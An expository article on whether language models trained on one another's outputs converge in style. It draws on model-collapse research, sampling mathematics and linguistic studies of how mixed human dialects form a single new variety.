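# Stylistic Convergence Across Model Generations Trained on Each Other's Outputs

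## What convergence between language models means

Convergence between language models is the tendency of different models, or successive versions of one model, to produce increasingly similar text. A language model is a program that generates text, and it learns its habits from the text its developers train it on. Before the release of ChatGPT in 2022, people had written nearly all of that text. Since then, model-written text has spread across the web and into training datasets, so new models learn partly from the output of older ones. Researchers worry that this loop reduces variety, first by removing unusual words and constructions and perhaps later by removing unusual ideas.

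"Convergence" has several meanings, and studies that appear to contradict each other have sometimes measured different things. Telling these meanings apart requires some knowledge of how a model acquires its writing style.

### How developers build a model and how it produces text

Developers first train a base model, whose only job is to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is unusually well documented because the institute published the training data and intermediate versions along with the finished models. The paper *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the institute trained the base models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, scientific papers and similar material, then on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, and then on a set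 of long documents. A base model continues any text, so it may follow a question with an answer or with another question.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on prompts paired with example answers. In preference training, it trains on better and worse answers to the same prompt and shifts toward the better ones. In reinforcement learning, it generates its own answers, and a reward strengthens the ones that pass some check, such as a correct result in mathematics. The larger Olmo 3 model took about 47 days of base training on a cluster of 1,024 processors and only about 9 days of post-training, yet much of what users recognize as an assistant's manner comes from post-training.

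Developers then repeat the process with revised data. Each round of training is a model generation, which means a release in industry and a retraining step in an experiment. A lineage is a series of models from one developer or one starting model.

A trained model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step. This is sampling, and it is why the same prompt can yield different answers. A setting called temperature, written *T*, reshapes the probabilities before each draw:

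$$P_T(v) = \frac{P(v)^{1/T}}{\sum_{w} P(w)^{1/T}}$$

Here *P*(*v*) is the probability that the model originally assigned to token *v*, and the sum runs over all tokens. Suppose a model about to name a tree gives *oak* 50%, *maple* 30% and *birch* 20%. A temperature of 1 leaves these probabilities unchanged. *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) explains that as the temperature approaches 0, the probability of the most likely token approaches 100%. At 0.5, *oak* rises to about 66% and *birch* falls to about 11%. Temperatures above 1 flatten the distribution, which *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) describes as a way to get more varied samples. At 2, *oak* drops to about 42%.

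Raising the temperature only partly fixes monotony. *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output* (2025) found that higher temperatures at first made stories and poems more original, but past a point that differed by task, the loss of quality outweighed the gain.

### Style and perspective

A text's style is its vocabulary, syntax, punctuation, and organization into paragraphs, headings and lists. Its perspective is the ideas, facts and values that appear in it. For example, if two answers to a question about city transport both recommend trams, one in a bulleted list under headings and the other in plain paragraphs, they share a perspective but differ in style. If both used the bulleted layout but one recommended buses, they would share a style but differ in perspective.

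*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) asked eight people to rate how similar pairs of model responses were. Their overall ratings correlated more strongly with similarity of meaning (0.71 with form held constant) than with similarity of form (0.33 with meaning held constant). The paper also compared 18 current models on 25 measures and found that their responses were similar in general meaning but very different in wording, formatting and habitual openings and closings.

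In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. The largest group of answers expressed the same idea, that time is a river, in many different wordings. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) dispute much else in that study in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, but when they repeated the exercise with 15 models, 80.5% of the 750 answers used a river.

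Style and perspective can vary independently in this way because different parts of training affect them. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) fine-tuned a base model on general examples plus 30 metaphors in the form "X is a Y". None of the 30 concerned time, nostalgia, doubt or language. The model learned the form, and its metaphors on each of those four topics tended toward a single image, which could not have come from the fine-tuning examples. The test covered one fairly small model and one kind of writing, but it distinguishes a form learned during fine-tuning from an idea that was apparently present before it.

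Confusing style with content can mislead researchers about which models are unusual. In pilot work for *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026), ERNIE 4.5 appeared to be the clearest outlier in content in an automatic comparison of free-form answers, but inspection showed that the distance came from its wordiness and formatting. When the models were limited to one-word answers, ERNIE was in the more conformist half.

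### Variety within a model and variety between models

Within-model diversity is how much one model's answers to the same prompt vary over repeated sampling. Between-model diversity is how much different models' answers to the same prompt differ. For example, suppose two imaginary models, A and B, are given the prompt "Name a tree."

| Behavior of the two models | Chance that two answers from the same model match | Chance that an answer from A matches one from B |
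|---|---|---|
| A always gives *oak*, B always gives *maple* | 100% | 0% |
| Both draw evenly from *oak*, *maple*, *birch* and *willow* | 25% | 25% |
| Both always give *oak* | 100% | 100% |

If model A always answers "oak" when asked to name a tree and model B always answers "maple", neither model has any variety, but a person who consults both gets two different trees. If both models instead choose evenly among the same four trees, each is varied, but nobody could tell them apart by their answers. An answer from A then differs from an answer from B three times out of four, as often as two answers from A differ from each other. A raw difference between models therefore means little unless it is compared with how often each model's own answers differ.

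Real models show both kinds of sameness. Parikh put 96 prompts of this sort to 105 models, up to eight times each. The most common tree was *oak* and the most common tool was *hammer*, each making up 95% of the answers to its prompt. Asked to pick a word, the models answered *serendipity* 46% of the time. A model can also give the same answer every time but differ from the other models' usual choice. Claude Fable 5 named *gouda* as a cheese and *mango* as a fruit in all eight runs.

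Jiang and colleagues call the two kinds of sameness intra-model repetition and inter-model homogeneity, and they regard the second as more serious. Someone tired of one model's answers can switch to another, and a developer can combine several models to try to get a wider range, but neither helps much if all the models give the same answers.

### How one model's text reaches another

Synthetic text is model-written text that a developer uses for training. Developers scrape the web for training data, and the pages they collect now include output from many companies' models (Vu, Reeves and Wenger, 2025, *What happens when generative AI models train recursively*). In distillation, a developer deliberately trains one model on another's outputs. Anthropic says rivals did this to its model Claude through millions of queries (Karim, 2026, *Stealing the mind of a machine*), and the United States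 accuses Chinese firms of distillation (Kobie, 2026, *What is AI distillation?*). Developers also use existing models to write example answers for fine-tuning, known as synthetic instruction data. A model can also serve as a judge that scores or ranks the answers another model trains on, so the new model picks up the judge's preferences even where it doesn't train on the judge's text.

One project can use several of these routes at once. For the version of Olmo 3 that reasons step by step, Ettinger and colleagues took many of the fine-tuning answers from two other developers' models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, and used test cases written by OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to select programming answers. Before training the larger model, they removed answers in which the model identified itself as something other than Olmo. A filter like that has no obvious way of detecting the other models' sentence rhythms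 in the answers that remain.

Some traits may pass between models through training data in which a filter would find no sign of them. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) describes experiments on "subliminal learning", in which researchers gave a teacher model a preference for owls and then trained a student model on the teacher's output. The output had nothing to do with owls, but the student still acquired the preference. This happened only when teacher and student derived from the same starting model, so the effect seems stronger within a lineage than between unrelated models.

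Model judges may also narrow output by leading developers to reward one supposed consensus where people want different things. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of many model responses and found that model judges matched human ratings less well on responses where people's tastes differed.

### Model collapse, and why it differs from convergence

Model collapse is the loss of rare content, and later of quality, when developers train models repeatedly on model-written text. The tail of a body of text is the many rare words, constructions and ideas that together make up a small share of it. Any finite sample from a model will miss part of the tail by chance. A next model trained on that sample alone cannot learn the missing items, and its own output misses still more. Xie and Hu note that low temperature speeds up the loss because it removes unlikely words from the next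 model's training text.

How serious the problem is depends on what developers do with the old data. In the replace regime, each generation trains only on new synthetic text from the previous model. In the accumulate regime, developers keep all earlier data, including the human text, and add the synthetic text to it. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) showed in a simple mathematical model that error grows without limit under replacement but stays below a fixed bound under accumulation. Vu and colleagues think actual practice is closest to accumulating data and then training on a fixed-size sample of it, because computing power is limited.

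Researchers disagree about model collapse partly because they define it differently. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, examined 28 papers and found eight definitions, ranging from any rise in average error to the disappearance of the tail. They argue that the most alarming forecasts depend on the replace regime, which they consider unrealistic, but they take the threat to the tail seriously. A model's average error can hold steady while it gets worse at rare material, so a bound on average error does not guarantee that variety survives.

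Collapse also differs from convergence and can work against it. Suppose models A and B both start with the even spread of four trees, and each developer retrains only on its own model's output. In the long run each lineage settles on a single tree, and the chance that both settle on the same one is only one in four. Usually the two models would end up different, with A giving only oaks, say, and B only maples. If A and B also train on each other's text, whatever becomes common in one can become common in the other. This exchange can also bring a model ideas its own data lacked. Vu and colleagues found in their experiments that models gained from unfamiliar material and that their performance on shared tasks grew more alike.

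### Other reasons for likeness

Models can resemble each other without having trained on one another's text. One reason is that many developers have used the same human-written sources, including Wikipedia and Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. Word frequency does not explain the result, though. In just 14 of Parikh's 96 categories, the models' most common answer was also the one of their answers that appears most often in ordinary text, and *serendipity* ranked 113th of 122 on that measure. If human text is responsible, the models must be picking up something subtler than word frequency, perhaps which examples people treat as typical.

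Similar post-training may also explain the convergence, since developers use much the same methods to produce much the same kind of helpful assistant. In Parikh's census, the most conformist models were heavily post-trained assistants from the major companies, and the most divergent were lightly tuned models and ones that hobbyists had adapted to play characters. Fortier and colleagues reply that fine-tuning reveals and amplifies a sameness that base models already have.

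The remaining possible cause is training on each other's text, which is hard to separate from the first two. Synthetic instruction data is part of post-training, but it is also written by other models. Recent base models have not learned only from human writing either, because the web contains model output and some developers, including the makers of Olmo 3, add model-written reasoning text before post-training begins. Jiang and colleagues documented the similarity between models but wrote that its causes remained unclear, and suggested shared data pipelines or contamination by synthetic text.

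Two questions follow, and evidence on one does not settle the other.

Studies disagree on whether language models are becoming more alike. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (2026) reports that answers from different companies' models moved closer together between 2023 and 2026, whereas Qiu and colleagues found that models from 2024 to 2026 grew further apart on 14 of the 21 measures that changed significantly. Similarity is also hard to interpret without a baseline, because answers to the same prompt share a topic and much of their vocabulary. When Schaeffer and colleagues reanalyzed the Hivemind evidence, they found that between 20% and 32% of answer pairs expressing different ideas passed the original study's threshold for high similarity. The original study's pairs passed it two to three times as often, so this baseline accounts for only part of the similarity.

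To test whether language models converge in style because they train on one another's text, researchers have to vary the amount and source of synthetic text while holding the human data and post-training fixed. They can rarely make that comparison with released models, because developers change many things between releases and disclose few of them.

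## How mixed human dialects become one variety

Linguists can sometimes compare a new dialect with the dialects it came from. Similar comparisons are rarely possible for released language models. When people from many regions settle in a new place, records often show where they came from and in what numbers, and recordings show how their children and grandchildren spoke. Researchers can then see which of the settlers' forms survived and look for the reasons. The settlers' related dialects often mix to form a koine, a new and fairly uniform variety.

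### What happens to competing forms

People in a newly mixed community hear several ways of saying the same thing, called variants. *Contact and new varieties* (Kerswill, 2010) traces new dialects to the countless adjustments that speakers make toward the people they talk to, which linguists call accommodation. Linguists distinguish five effects on the variants.

Dialect leveling is the loss of forms that are used by a minority or are strongly marked (unusual or conspicuously regional). For example, laborers from northern India who settled in South Africa from the nineteenth century spoke several dialects of Bhojpuri, a relative of Hindi. Those from the east, a minority among the settlers, had a special present-tense verb meaning "is not," which left no trace in South African Bhojpuri.

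Simplification makes grammar more regular or removes distinctions from it. Country people near Høyanger, a Norwegian factory town that grew up around 1920, used *komme* for "to come" but *kjeme* for the present tense. The town's new dialect uses *komme* for both.

Interdialect forms are compromises that appear in none of the original dialects. Høyanger drew settlers from both western and eastern Norway, and the local word for "the boys" joins an eastern stem to a western ending.

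In reallocation, competing variants survive by taking on different functions. *Creating a New Town koine* (Kerswill and Williams, 2000) describes a case from the Fens in eastern England, where people from two dialect regions settled on newly drained land in the seventeenth century. Each group had its own pronunciation of the vowel in *kite* and *slide*. Their descendants kept both pronunciations, using one before consonants like the *t* in *kite* and the other before consonants like the *d* in *slide*.

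Focusing is the process by which speakers come to share norms, so that fewer variants remain and a listener can better predict who will use which. Riddle, a man from the first generation born in colonial New Zealand, sometimes said *face* and *goat* with steady, Scottish-sounding vowels and sometimes with wide diphthongs, vowels that glide from one sound to another. Speakers of New Zealand English later settled on the diphthongs.

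### New Zealand English and the majority rule

*Determinism in dialect contact* (Franke 2018) reports that New Zealand had about 2,000 English speakers in 1840 and 470,000 in 1881. Between 1946 and 1948, a mobile unit of the national broadcaster recorded elderly New Zealanders' memories of the colony's early days. Some of them had been among the first children to grow up there. The British linguist Peter Trudgill and three colleagues later analyzed the speech of 83 of them, who came from 34 places and were born between 1850 and 1889. The recordings are the closest thing to direct evidence of a colonial dialect taking shape, but they were made decades after the speakers' childhoods, and Kerswill notes that they heavily overrepresent rural areas.

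Trudgill divided the process into three stages, roughly one per generation. In the first, rudimentary leveling, adult migrants dropped forms that few of their new neighbors used. For example, many people in southeastern England at the time pronounced *village* with a *w*, but none of the recorded New Zealanders did.

The migrants' children grew up hearing extremely varied speech and had no established local dialect to copy, so in Trudgill's account they picked features from the adults around them as if "from a kind of supermarket." Malcolm Ritchie, born to Scottish parents in 1866, used an Irish-sounding *t* or *d* for *th*, dropped his *h*'s like many English people, distinguished *which* from *witch* like a Scot, and said *wadn* for *wasn't* as people did in southwestern England. Two other members of the Ritchie family, related by marriage, had gone to school together and shared a household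 for years, yet they pronounced *trap*, *dress* and *r* differently. Leveling continued in this generation because children rarely picked up forms below some threshold of frequency.

Later generations settled on one variety, a process called focusing. By about 1900 New Zealand English was very uniform from place to place, except that people in the far south still pronounced the *r* in words like *arm*.

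Trudgill's central claim is that the variant most common among the first native-born generation usually became the standard one. About a quarter of the recorded speakers dropped the *h* in words like *hammer*, and later New Zealand English kept the *h*. About three-quarters had at least some of the broad diphthongs, which also survived. The surviving forms came from different places and social classes, which suggests that children weren't simply imitating the most respected speakers.

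The known exception concerns the weak vowel in words such as *rabbit* and *roses*. Some settlers used a short *i* there, and others used the neutral vowel heard at the end of *sofa*. The neutral vowel made up only 32% of the recorded instances, yet it became the norm in New Zealand, where *boxes* and *boxers* now sound the same. Trudgill argues that the neutral vowel is the unmarked form, the more basic and less distinctive of the two, and that unmarked forms can become the norm even when they start in the minority. Kerswill considers this rather after the fact, and Trudgill conceded that the argument was not strong.

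A majority rule also fails to explain why the whole country ended up with one accent. Settlements had somewhat different mixes of dialects, so each should have developed somewhat different speech. That did happen in Odda and Tyssedal, two Norwegian industrial towns about five kilometers apart. Kerswill, in *Dialect Levelling, Koineisation and the Speech of the Adult Migrant*, compares their early workforces with the dialects that resulted:

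| | Odda | Tyssedal |
|---|---|---|
| Workers from western Norway | 81% | 36% |
| Workers from eastern Norway | 5% | 35% |
| Word for "I" | *eg* (western) | *jei* (eastern) |
| Word for "to throw" | *kasta* (western) | *kaste* (eastern) |

Odda fits the majority rule well. Tyssedal fits less well. Its western and eastern workers were almost equal in number, but its dialect took the eastern form of all five features that distinguish the two towns in the comparison. The towns show that mixing within a community doesn't by itself make different communities speak alike. New Zealanders moved around a great deal, which may have spread one variety across the country, but Kerswill finds it hard to see how people in scattered settlements became familiar enough with it to adopt it.

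### Milton Keynes: which children create the new dialect

Most studies of koines reconstruct a process that finished long ago, but Kerswill and Williams studied a koine as it formed in Milton Keynes, about 80 kilometers northwest of London. The British government designated the town for development in 1967. About three-quarters of the newcomers came from southeastern England, and nearly half of those came from London.

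In 1991 the researchers recorded 48 working-class children, eight boys and eight girls at each of the ages four, eight and twelve. All the children had been born in the town or had arrived before the age of two. The researchers also recorded each child's main caregiver, nearly always the mother, and six elderly lifelong residents of the area. The children chatted, named objects, described pictures and, if they were old enough, read word lists. The researchers then measured ten features of pronunciation, four for consonants and six for vowels. For example, they checked whether a child said *three* as *free* or replaced the *t* in *letter* with a catch in the throat.

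One of the most informative features was the end of the vowel in *goat*. Younger people in the region were moving it toward the front of the mouth, to the point where listeners sometimes mistook *coke* for *cake*. The researchers scored each speaker from 0, for northern and Scottish pronunciations, to 3, for the most advanced form of the change. Kerswill and Williams (2005), in *New towns and koineization*, report these scores for families whose caregiver came from the southeast:

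| Age of children | Caregivers' average | Children's average | Spread among children (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.47 | 1.52 | 0.49 |
| 8 | 1.44 | 1.80 | 0.35 |
| 12 | 1.31 | 1.70 | 0.31 |

The four-year-olds spoke much like their caregivers, and those whose caregivers scored higher tended to score higher themselves. Among the eight- and twelve-year-olds, that link was not statistically significant. The older children also spoke more like one another, as one would expect if they were settling on a norm of their own.

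Kerswill and Williams conclude that the oldest children led the development of the new dialect. In their analysis of all ten features together, the four- and eight-year-olds largely overlapped, while the twelve-year-olds stood apart. The evidence from the *goat* vowel alone is less clear. Twelve-year-olds used fronted versions most often, about 72% of the time against 67% for eight-year-olds, but the eight-year-olds used the most extreme version more often, so their average score was higher. Among the twelve-year-olds, the highest scorers were sociable children with many friends at school, and most of the lowest scorers were loners or somewhat apart from their classmates.

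These are different children at different ages, so the comparison cannot prove that individuals changed as they grew up. But one boy, James, did change quickly. His parents came from Perth in Scotland, and he had a Scottish accent at four, but eighteen months later he sounded like his southern English friends.

Milton Keynes also complicates the majority rule. The most common vowel in *mouth* among the newcomers was the one used by most mothers from southeastern England outside London, but the town's girls hardly used it. They preferred a vowel close to that of Received Pronunciation, the traditional prestige accent of England. The same vowel was taking over in Reading, an older town of similar size, so the children may have been following a majority in the wider region. They may also have chosen it because it belonged to none of the competing local accents. The study found little or no simplification,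 perhaps because the incoming dialects were already so similar.

The speed of focusing varies between communities. In Milton Keynes it was well under way among the first children born there, which Kerswill and Williams attribute to the similar dialects, the high proportion of children and the ease of making friends at school. In Høyanger, where the original dialects differed more and managers and workers lived in separate housing, it took a generation longer. On the Norwegian Arctic islands of Spitsbergen, families stayed about ten years on average and spent long summers back home, so children had no stable group of peers to converge with and kept mixing dialects and switching between them.

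### Does frequency decide everything?

Under Trudgill's deterministic theory, anyone who knew the settlers' dialects and how many people spoke each could predict the new dialect quite precisely. In *Colonial Dialect Contact in the History of European Languages* (2008), Trudgill defended the theory against linguists who thought that people create a new dialect partly to express a new identity. As Franke summarizes the argument, people coordinate their behavior automatically, and dialects mix mechanically as a result of who talks to whom. A shared identity may grow out of the new dialect, but it does not cause it. One example is medieval Ireland, where English settlers' texts contain a word for "each" that blends two English regional forms. Trudgill thought it implausible that those settlers were trying to set themselves apart as a nation.

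Several linguists replied to Trudgill's theory. Donald Tuten holds that speakers accommodate to one another to promote a sense of common identity. Janet Holmes and Paul Kerswill answered that contact alone is not enough to explain the outcome, because people arrive with attitudes toward different ways of speaking. Those attitudes affect whom people talk to and how often, and can determine which variant survives when none has a clear majority. Miriam Meyerhoff had already found that, for several features, the recorded New Zealanders' speech depended on where their parents came from, although Trudgill's theory implied that it shouldn't.

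Høyanger provides the clearest evidence that attitudes can override frequency. The linguist Randi Solheim found that many of the town's common words took eastern forms even though few settlers came from the east, and attributed this to the prestige of the eastern managers and engineers. The first generation to grow up in the new town also used the eastern *ikke* ("not") and *jeg* ("I") alongside the western *ikkje* and *eg*, but the next generation went back to the western words almost entirely. Norwegians treat these words as signs of region and class, and some townspeople told Solheim that the eastern ones didn't belong in a western dialect.

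Kerswill accepts that numbers predict the New Zealand outcome fairly well, but not that children there grew up free of social influence. Class divisions appeared very early in larger settlements such as Christchurch. Kerswill agrees with Trudgill that identity probably had no role at the very beginning.

Headcounts can also mislead because settlers arrive at different times. According to the founder principle, developed by the linguist Salikoko Mufwene in work on creole languages, the first settlers have an outsized influence because later arrivals and their children learn the speech they find in place. Evidence from Milton Keynes supports this only in part. The first children to grow up in the new town set the model for later children, but the villagers who already lived there had almost no influence on its dialect. Two local pronunciations of *mouth* made up nearly 90% of the elderly residents'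 usage, and teenagers recorded in 1996 never used either. Founders evidently matter less when newcomers vastly outnumber them and rarely talk to them.

A separate objection is that neutral copying would be too slow. In neutral copying, people copy what they hear with no preference for any variant, so each variant's share stays the same on average. One variant can still take over by drift, the accumulated effect of chance, but this is slow in a large population. In *Modeling Language Change* (2009), Baxter, Blythe, Croft and McKane tested Trudgill's theory with a mathematical model of neutral copying. They concluded that it would have taken far too long to produce New Zealand English in the few generations available, so the frequency of variants and of contact between speakers could not be the whole explanation.

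The majority rule therefore seems to need a further ingredient, a tendency to favor whatever is already common. Burridge and Vaux (2026), in *Statistical physics of language change inferred from time evolving maps*, include one in a model that they fitted to six vocabulary choices in the United States, such as *soda*, *pop* or *coke*. Their data came from an online survey with close to 100,000 responses. For two variants in a community where everyone mixes evenly, the model reduces to

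$$\frac{dx}{dt} = 2s\,x(1-x) + \beta\,x(1-x)(2x-1)$$

Here *x* is the share of people using one variant, *s* is any built-in advantage that variant has, and *β* is the strength of accommodation, which here means the extra pull of the locally common form. If both *s* and *β* are zero, the share does not change, as with neutral copying. If only accommodation operates, a variant that starts above 50% goes on to take over and one that starts below 50% disappears. A built-in advantage lowers the starting share needed to win to

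$$x^* = \frac{\beta - 2s}{2\beta}$$

Burridge and Vaux estimated *β* at about 0.2 for several of the variables. With that value, an advantage of 0.04 would lower the threshold from 50% to 30%, enough for a variant starting at 32% to win, as New Zealand's neutral vowel did. The estimate comes from American vocabulary, so it doesn't explain the New Zealand vowel, but the calculation illustrates how one process can produce both a majority rule and an exception for easier forms.

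The same study found that accommodation can also keep regions different. About 6% of Americans moved to another county each year in the second half of the twentieth century. In a simulation with migration and local copying but no accommodation, the northeastern region where people say *sneakers* instead of *tennis shoes* largely disappeared. With accommodation and a small bias, the region survived because newcomers' speech had little effect on a large local majority. This partly supports Trudgill, since it shows that dialect boundaries can last without any appeal to identity. It doesn't rule identity out, because the model's bias term could include it.

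### London, where mixing has not produced uniformity

Multicultural London English emerged over the past few decades in parts of London with heavy immigration. *Multicultural London English and New-Dialect Formation* (Cheshire, 2023) reviews two projects that recorded young people and some older residents there. In Hackney, one of these areas, a survey found 26 first languages among schoolchildren. Many children begin learning English at nursery school, mostly from friends who speak a wide range of Englishes, and some of those friends are still learning the language themselves.

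Much of what followed matches the older cases. Speakers of traditional London English had become a minority, and young people of all backgrounds replaced their wide diphthongs in words like *face* and *price* with the narrower vowels common among immigrant families. Young people also often say *a apple* instead of *an apple*. This counts as simplification because it removes a distinction. But *a* was already the more common form in the mix, so frequency could explain the change equally well.

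The plural of *man* is an example of reallocation. Teenagers in the recordings used *man* for about 40% of plurals, *mans* for 27%, *men* for 21% and *mandem*, from Jamaican Creole, for 9%. *Men* mostly followed a number or an adjective, *mandem* usually meant the speaker's own friends, and *man* usually meant a particular group clear from context. *Man* also became a pronoun meaning roughly "I" or "one." With only 33 plurals and 11 uses of the pronoun, the percentages are a rough guide.

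Some changes began among a minority of speakers. In London, young people from immigrant backgrounds began to pronounce the *k* sound in words like *caught* further back in the mouth, which had no obvious source in the other kinds of English around them. Young people from long-established London families used this pronunciation more as they grew older and their circles of friends became more mixed.

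Yet the variety has not focused. Cheshire describes it as still "extremely variable" and places it mostly in the second of Trudgill's stages, before a stable dialect forms. New people keep arriving, so the mixing keeps starting again. Since these teenagers already have close and frequent contact, their case suggests that contact produces a uniform variety only if the mixture also stops changing.

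### Four predictions for language models

For language models, the equivalent of a settlement is a body of training text that several older models helped to write. The dialect studies suggest four things to look for in models trained on that text.

Majority forms should displace the others. If three out of four source models begin an answer by restating the question, their successors should do so more than three times out of four, and the other opening should fade. This prediction has the most support from human dialects, but it depends on identifying the right majority. The *mouth* vowel in Milton Keynes looked like an exception when compared with speech in the town, but not with speech across the region. A researcher who has seen only part of a model's training data could misidentify the majority in the same way.

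Simpler forms should become more common than their initial share would predict. The human evidence for this is weaker. It includes New Zealand's neutral vowel and the regularized verbs of the Norwegian towns, and Kerswill found adult migrants in Bergen making several of the same simplifications. But some of those forms were also common or prestigious, which could explain their spread. What counts as simple for a language model is also unclear. It may be a form that the model can easily predict, such as a stock phrase.

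Some surviving forms should be reallocated to different kinds of writing. Bulleted lists might take over in advice, for example, while plain paragraphs survive in letters. A study of advice alone would record the loss of plain paragraphs, and one that pooled all kinds of writing might miss the change.

Models that train heavily on one another's text should converge more than models that train mostly on their own lineage's output, just as people within the same Norwegian town came to speak alike while two towns stayed different from each other. A steady supply of new and varied human text could keep a single style from forming, as immigration has kept a single dialect from forming in London.

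### Where the comparison breaks down

Human koines, the new varieties that form when dialects mix, depend on children. In Milton Keynes, four-year-olds spoke like their parents, while older children followed their friends' speech. Language models don't go through this shift, because developers choose their training text and the models don't start to prefer the output of other new models as training goes on. Linguists also attribute much of the simplification in koines to adults, who learn new dialects less completely than children do. Language models have no clear equivalent of that difference.

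Accommodation between people happens face to face and in both directions, whereas only the new model changes when it trains on another's text. Accommodation also favors common forms beyond their share of use, which training to predict text does not. If 60% of the training text uses one of two words, a well-trained base model will use that word about 60% of the time. Other steps can add this advantage. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5, for instance, would raise the 60% to about 69%, and the next model would learn from that more lopsided text. Whether the majority form wins may therefore depend on how developers generate synthetic text.

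Finally, people care what their speech says about them. The young people of Høyanger gave up *ikke* because it sounded like the wrong region and class. A language model has no hometown or social class, so nothing comparable would lead it to revive a fading form. Its developers could revive one by rewarding a distinctive style or filtering out phrases that users associate with AI.

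## The mathematics of a model trained on its own text

In a long series of models, each trained on the last one's output, later models may write differently from the first, even though training a model to predict text should preserve the share of each word and construction. Mathematicians have found several reasons why this may happen. They usually study models far simpler than ChatGPT, because they can calculate exactly what one generation passes to the next only in simple cases.

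### How chance removes rare forms

*Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) analyzes a loop of n-gram models. An n-gram model predicts each word from the few words before it, by counting what followed them in its training text. A trigram model, for example, uses the previous two words. If that pair never appears in the training text, it uses only the last word, and if that fails, it uses overall word frequencies. In each generation, Riis fits a model to the current text, replaces some or all of that text with the model's output, and fits the next model to the result.

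In the simplest version, the model knows only how common each word is, and its output replaces all the old text. Suppose a word has frequency *p* and the model writes *M* words, drawing each one independently. A single draw misses the word with probability 1 − *p*, so the chance that all *M* draws miss it is

$$(1-p)^M$$

A word with a frequency of 1 in 10,000 appears twice on average in a batch of 20,000 words. But the chance that it doesn't appear is 0.9999 to the power of 20,000, or about 13.5%. The next model assigns zero probability to any word missing from its training batch, so the word can't come back.

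Nothing in this process disfavors the word. If its share in generation *t* is *μ<sub>t</sub>*, its share in the next generation has the following average and variance:

$$\mathbb{E}[\mu_{t+1}\mid\mu_t]=\mu_t, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(\mu_{t+1}\mid\mu_t)=\frac{\mu_t(1-\mu_t)}{M}$$

A word's average share stays the same, but each generation starts from the share the last one produced, so the random changes accumulate. These changes are much larger relative to a word's share when the word is rare. In a batch of 20,000 words, the standard deviation is about 71% of the share for a 1-in-10,000 word, but about 2% for a word that makes up a tenth of the text. Ventura, Plotkin and Roberts (2022) give the same reason for the stronger drift of rare forms in human languages.

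If the loop runs long enough, a word either vanishes or takes over the whole text. A word that starts with *k* of the *M* places takes over with probability *k*/*M* and vanishes with probability 1 − *k*/*M*, since no other odds would keep its average share constant. Population geneticists call this the Wright–Fisher model and use it to describe how gene variants spread or disappear by chance. *How individuals change language* notes that many superficially different models of copying produce the same pattern of descent, so the conclusion doesn't depend on one loop's details.

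Replacing only part of the text in each generation slows the loss but doesn't prevent it. A word that appears once has about a 37% chance of vanishing in a generation if the model's output replaces all the text, and about a 19% chance if it replaces a quarter. The word is equally likely to disappear eventually in either case. The retained text is a random part of the current mixture of human and model text, so the original human text gradually disappears too.

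Riis ran trigram models for 12 generations on the works of three authors and counted how many of the original words and three-word sequences remained:

| Author | Words left, 25% replaced | Words left, 100% replaced | Sequences left, 25% replaced | Sequences left, 100% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arthur Conan Doyle | 86.0% | 47.3% | 71.7% | 21.1% |
| Jane Austen | 84.7% | 44.9% | 66.1% | 16.9% |
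| Charles Darwin | 82.5% | 40.8% | 65.6% | 16.5% |

Three-word sequences disappear faster than words because a sequence survives only if all three of its words appear again in the same order. Once a sequence is gone, the model falls back on a shorter context that many other sentences share, and its prose becomes more generic. Drift can also remove unwanted features. When Riis planted rare variant spellings in Austen's text, the loop reduced them, but it also removed some of Austen's own rare words.

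Drift doesn't always make separate lineages more alike, because chance determines which common forms each one keeps, as in the earlier example of the four trees. But separate lineages usually lose the same rare forms. If two lineages start from the same text and never exchange any, a form with a 1% share has about a 98% chance of vanishing from both.

The size of real training sets greatly limits drift. If the model in the first example wrote 20 million words instead of 20,000, its chance of losing the 1-in-10,000 word would be almost zero. If a construction appears in 5% of a billion independently drawn sentences, its frequency would typically change by less than a thousandth of a percentage point per generation. Drift is more likely to matter for expressions that occur only a handful of times in a large collection, or for small sets of synthetic examples used for fine-tuning. It is somewhat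 stronger than the formula implies because words in the same document depend on one another, so a text contains fewer independent draws than words.

Blythe (2011) argues that drift should be the null model of language change, the explanation to test before proposing another. By that standard, if a common phrase or layout quickly takes over in models trained on huge datasets, chance is a poor explanation and something has probably favored it. Baxter and colleagues reasoned similarly when they concluded that neutral copying was too slow to have produced New Zealand English.

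### Selection by temperature and by filters

Selection changes how common a form is by favoring or filtering it. Unlike drift, it can be just as strong in a huge body of text as in a small one. As noted earlier, low-temperature sampling has this effect: a temperature of 0.5 raises a word's share from 60% to about 69% when it has a single rival. If the next model learns that proportion exactly and also samples at 0.5, the share rises to 84%, and one generation later it reaches 96%. Even at a temperature of 0.9, the share would rise from 60% to 76% after ten generations. At a temperature of zero, the less common word disappears in the first generation.

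Repeated low-temperature sampling therefore produces the majority rule that linguists observed in new dialects. It makes two lineages more alike if the same word is in the majority in both. If one lineage starts out using the word 60% of the time and the other 40%, they move apart.

People and software also filter text after a model has written it, by choosing which drafts to publish, ranking search results, removing duplicates and testing code. Riis divides such practices into two kinds. In descriptive publication, writers may plan ahead but apply no standard of quality, so they recycle whatever is typical. In normative publication, they check or score the text for qualities such as correctness or novelty.

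The difference matters most for patterns longer than the context a model uses. Consider the repeating sequence 00110011. A model that predicts from only the previous symbol learns that 0 and 1 are equally likely after either symbol, so its output is as random as coin flips. Each symbol and each pair still appears at its original frequency, but the longer pattern is lost. Riis measures this loss as the average number of extra bits needed to encode the original text using the short-context model's predictions. Here it is one bit for each block of three symbols. In prose, the equivalent might be fluent sentences that no longer form an argument.

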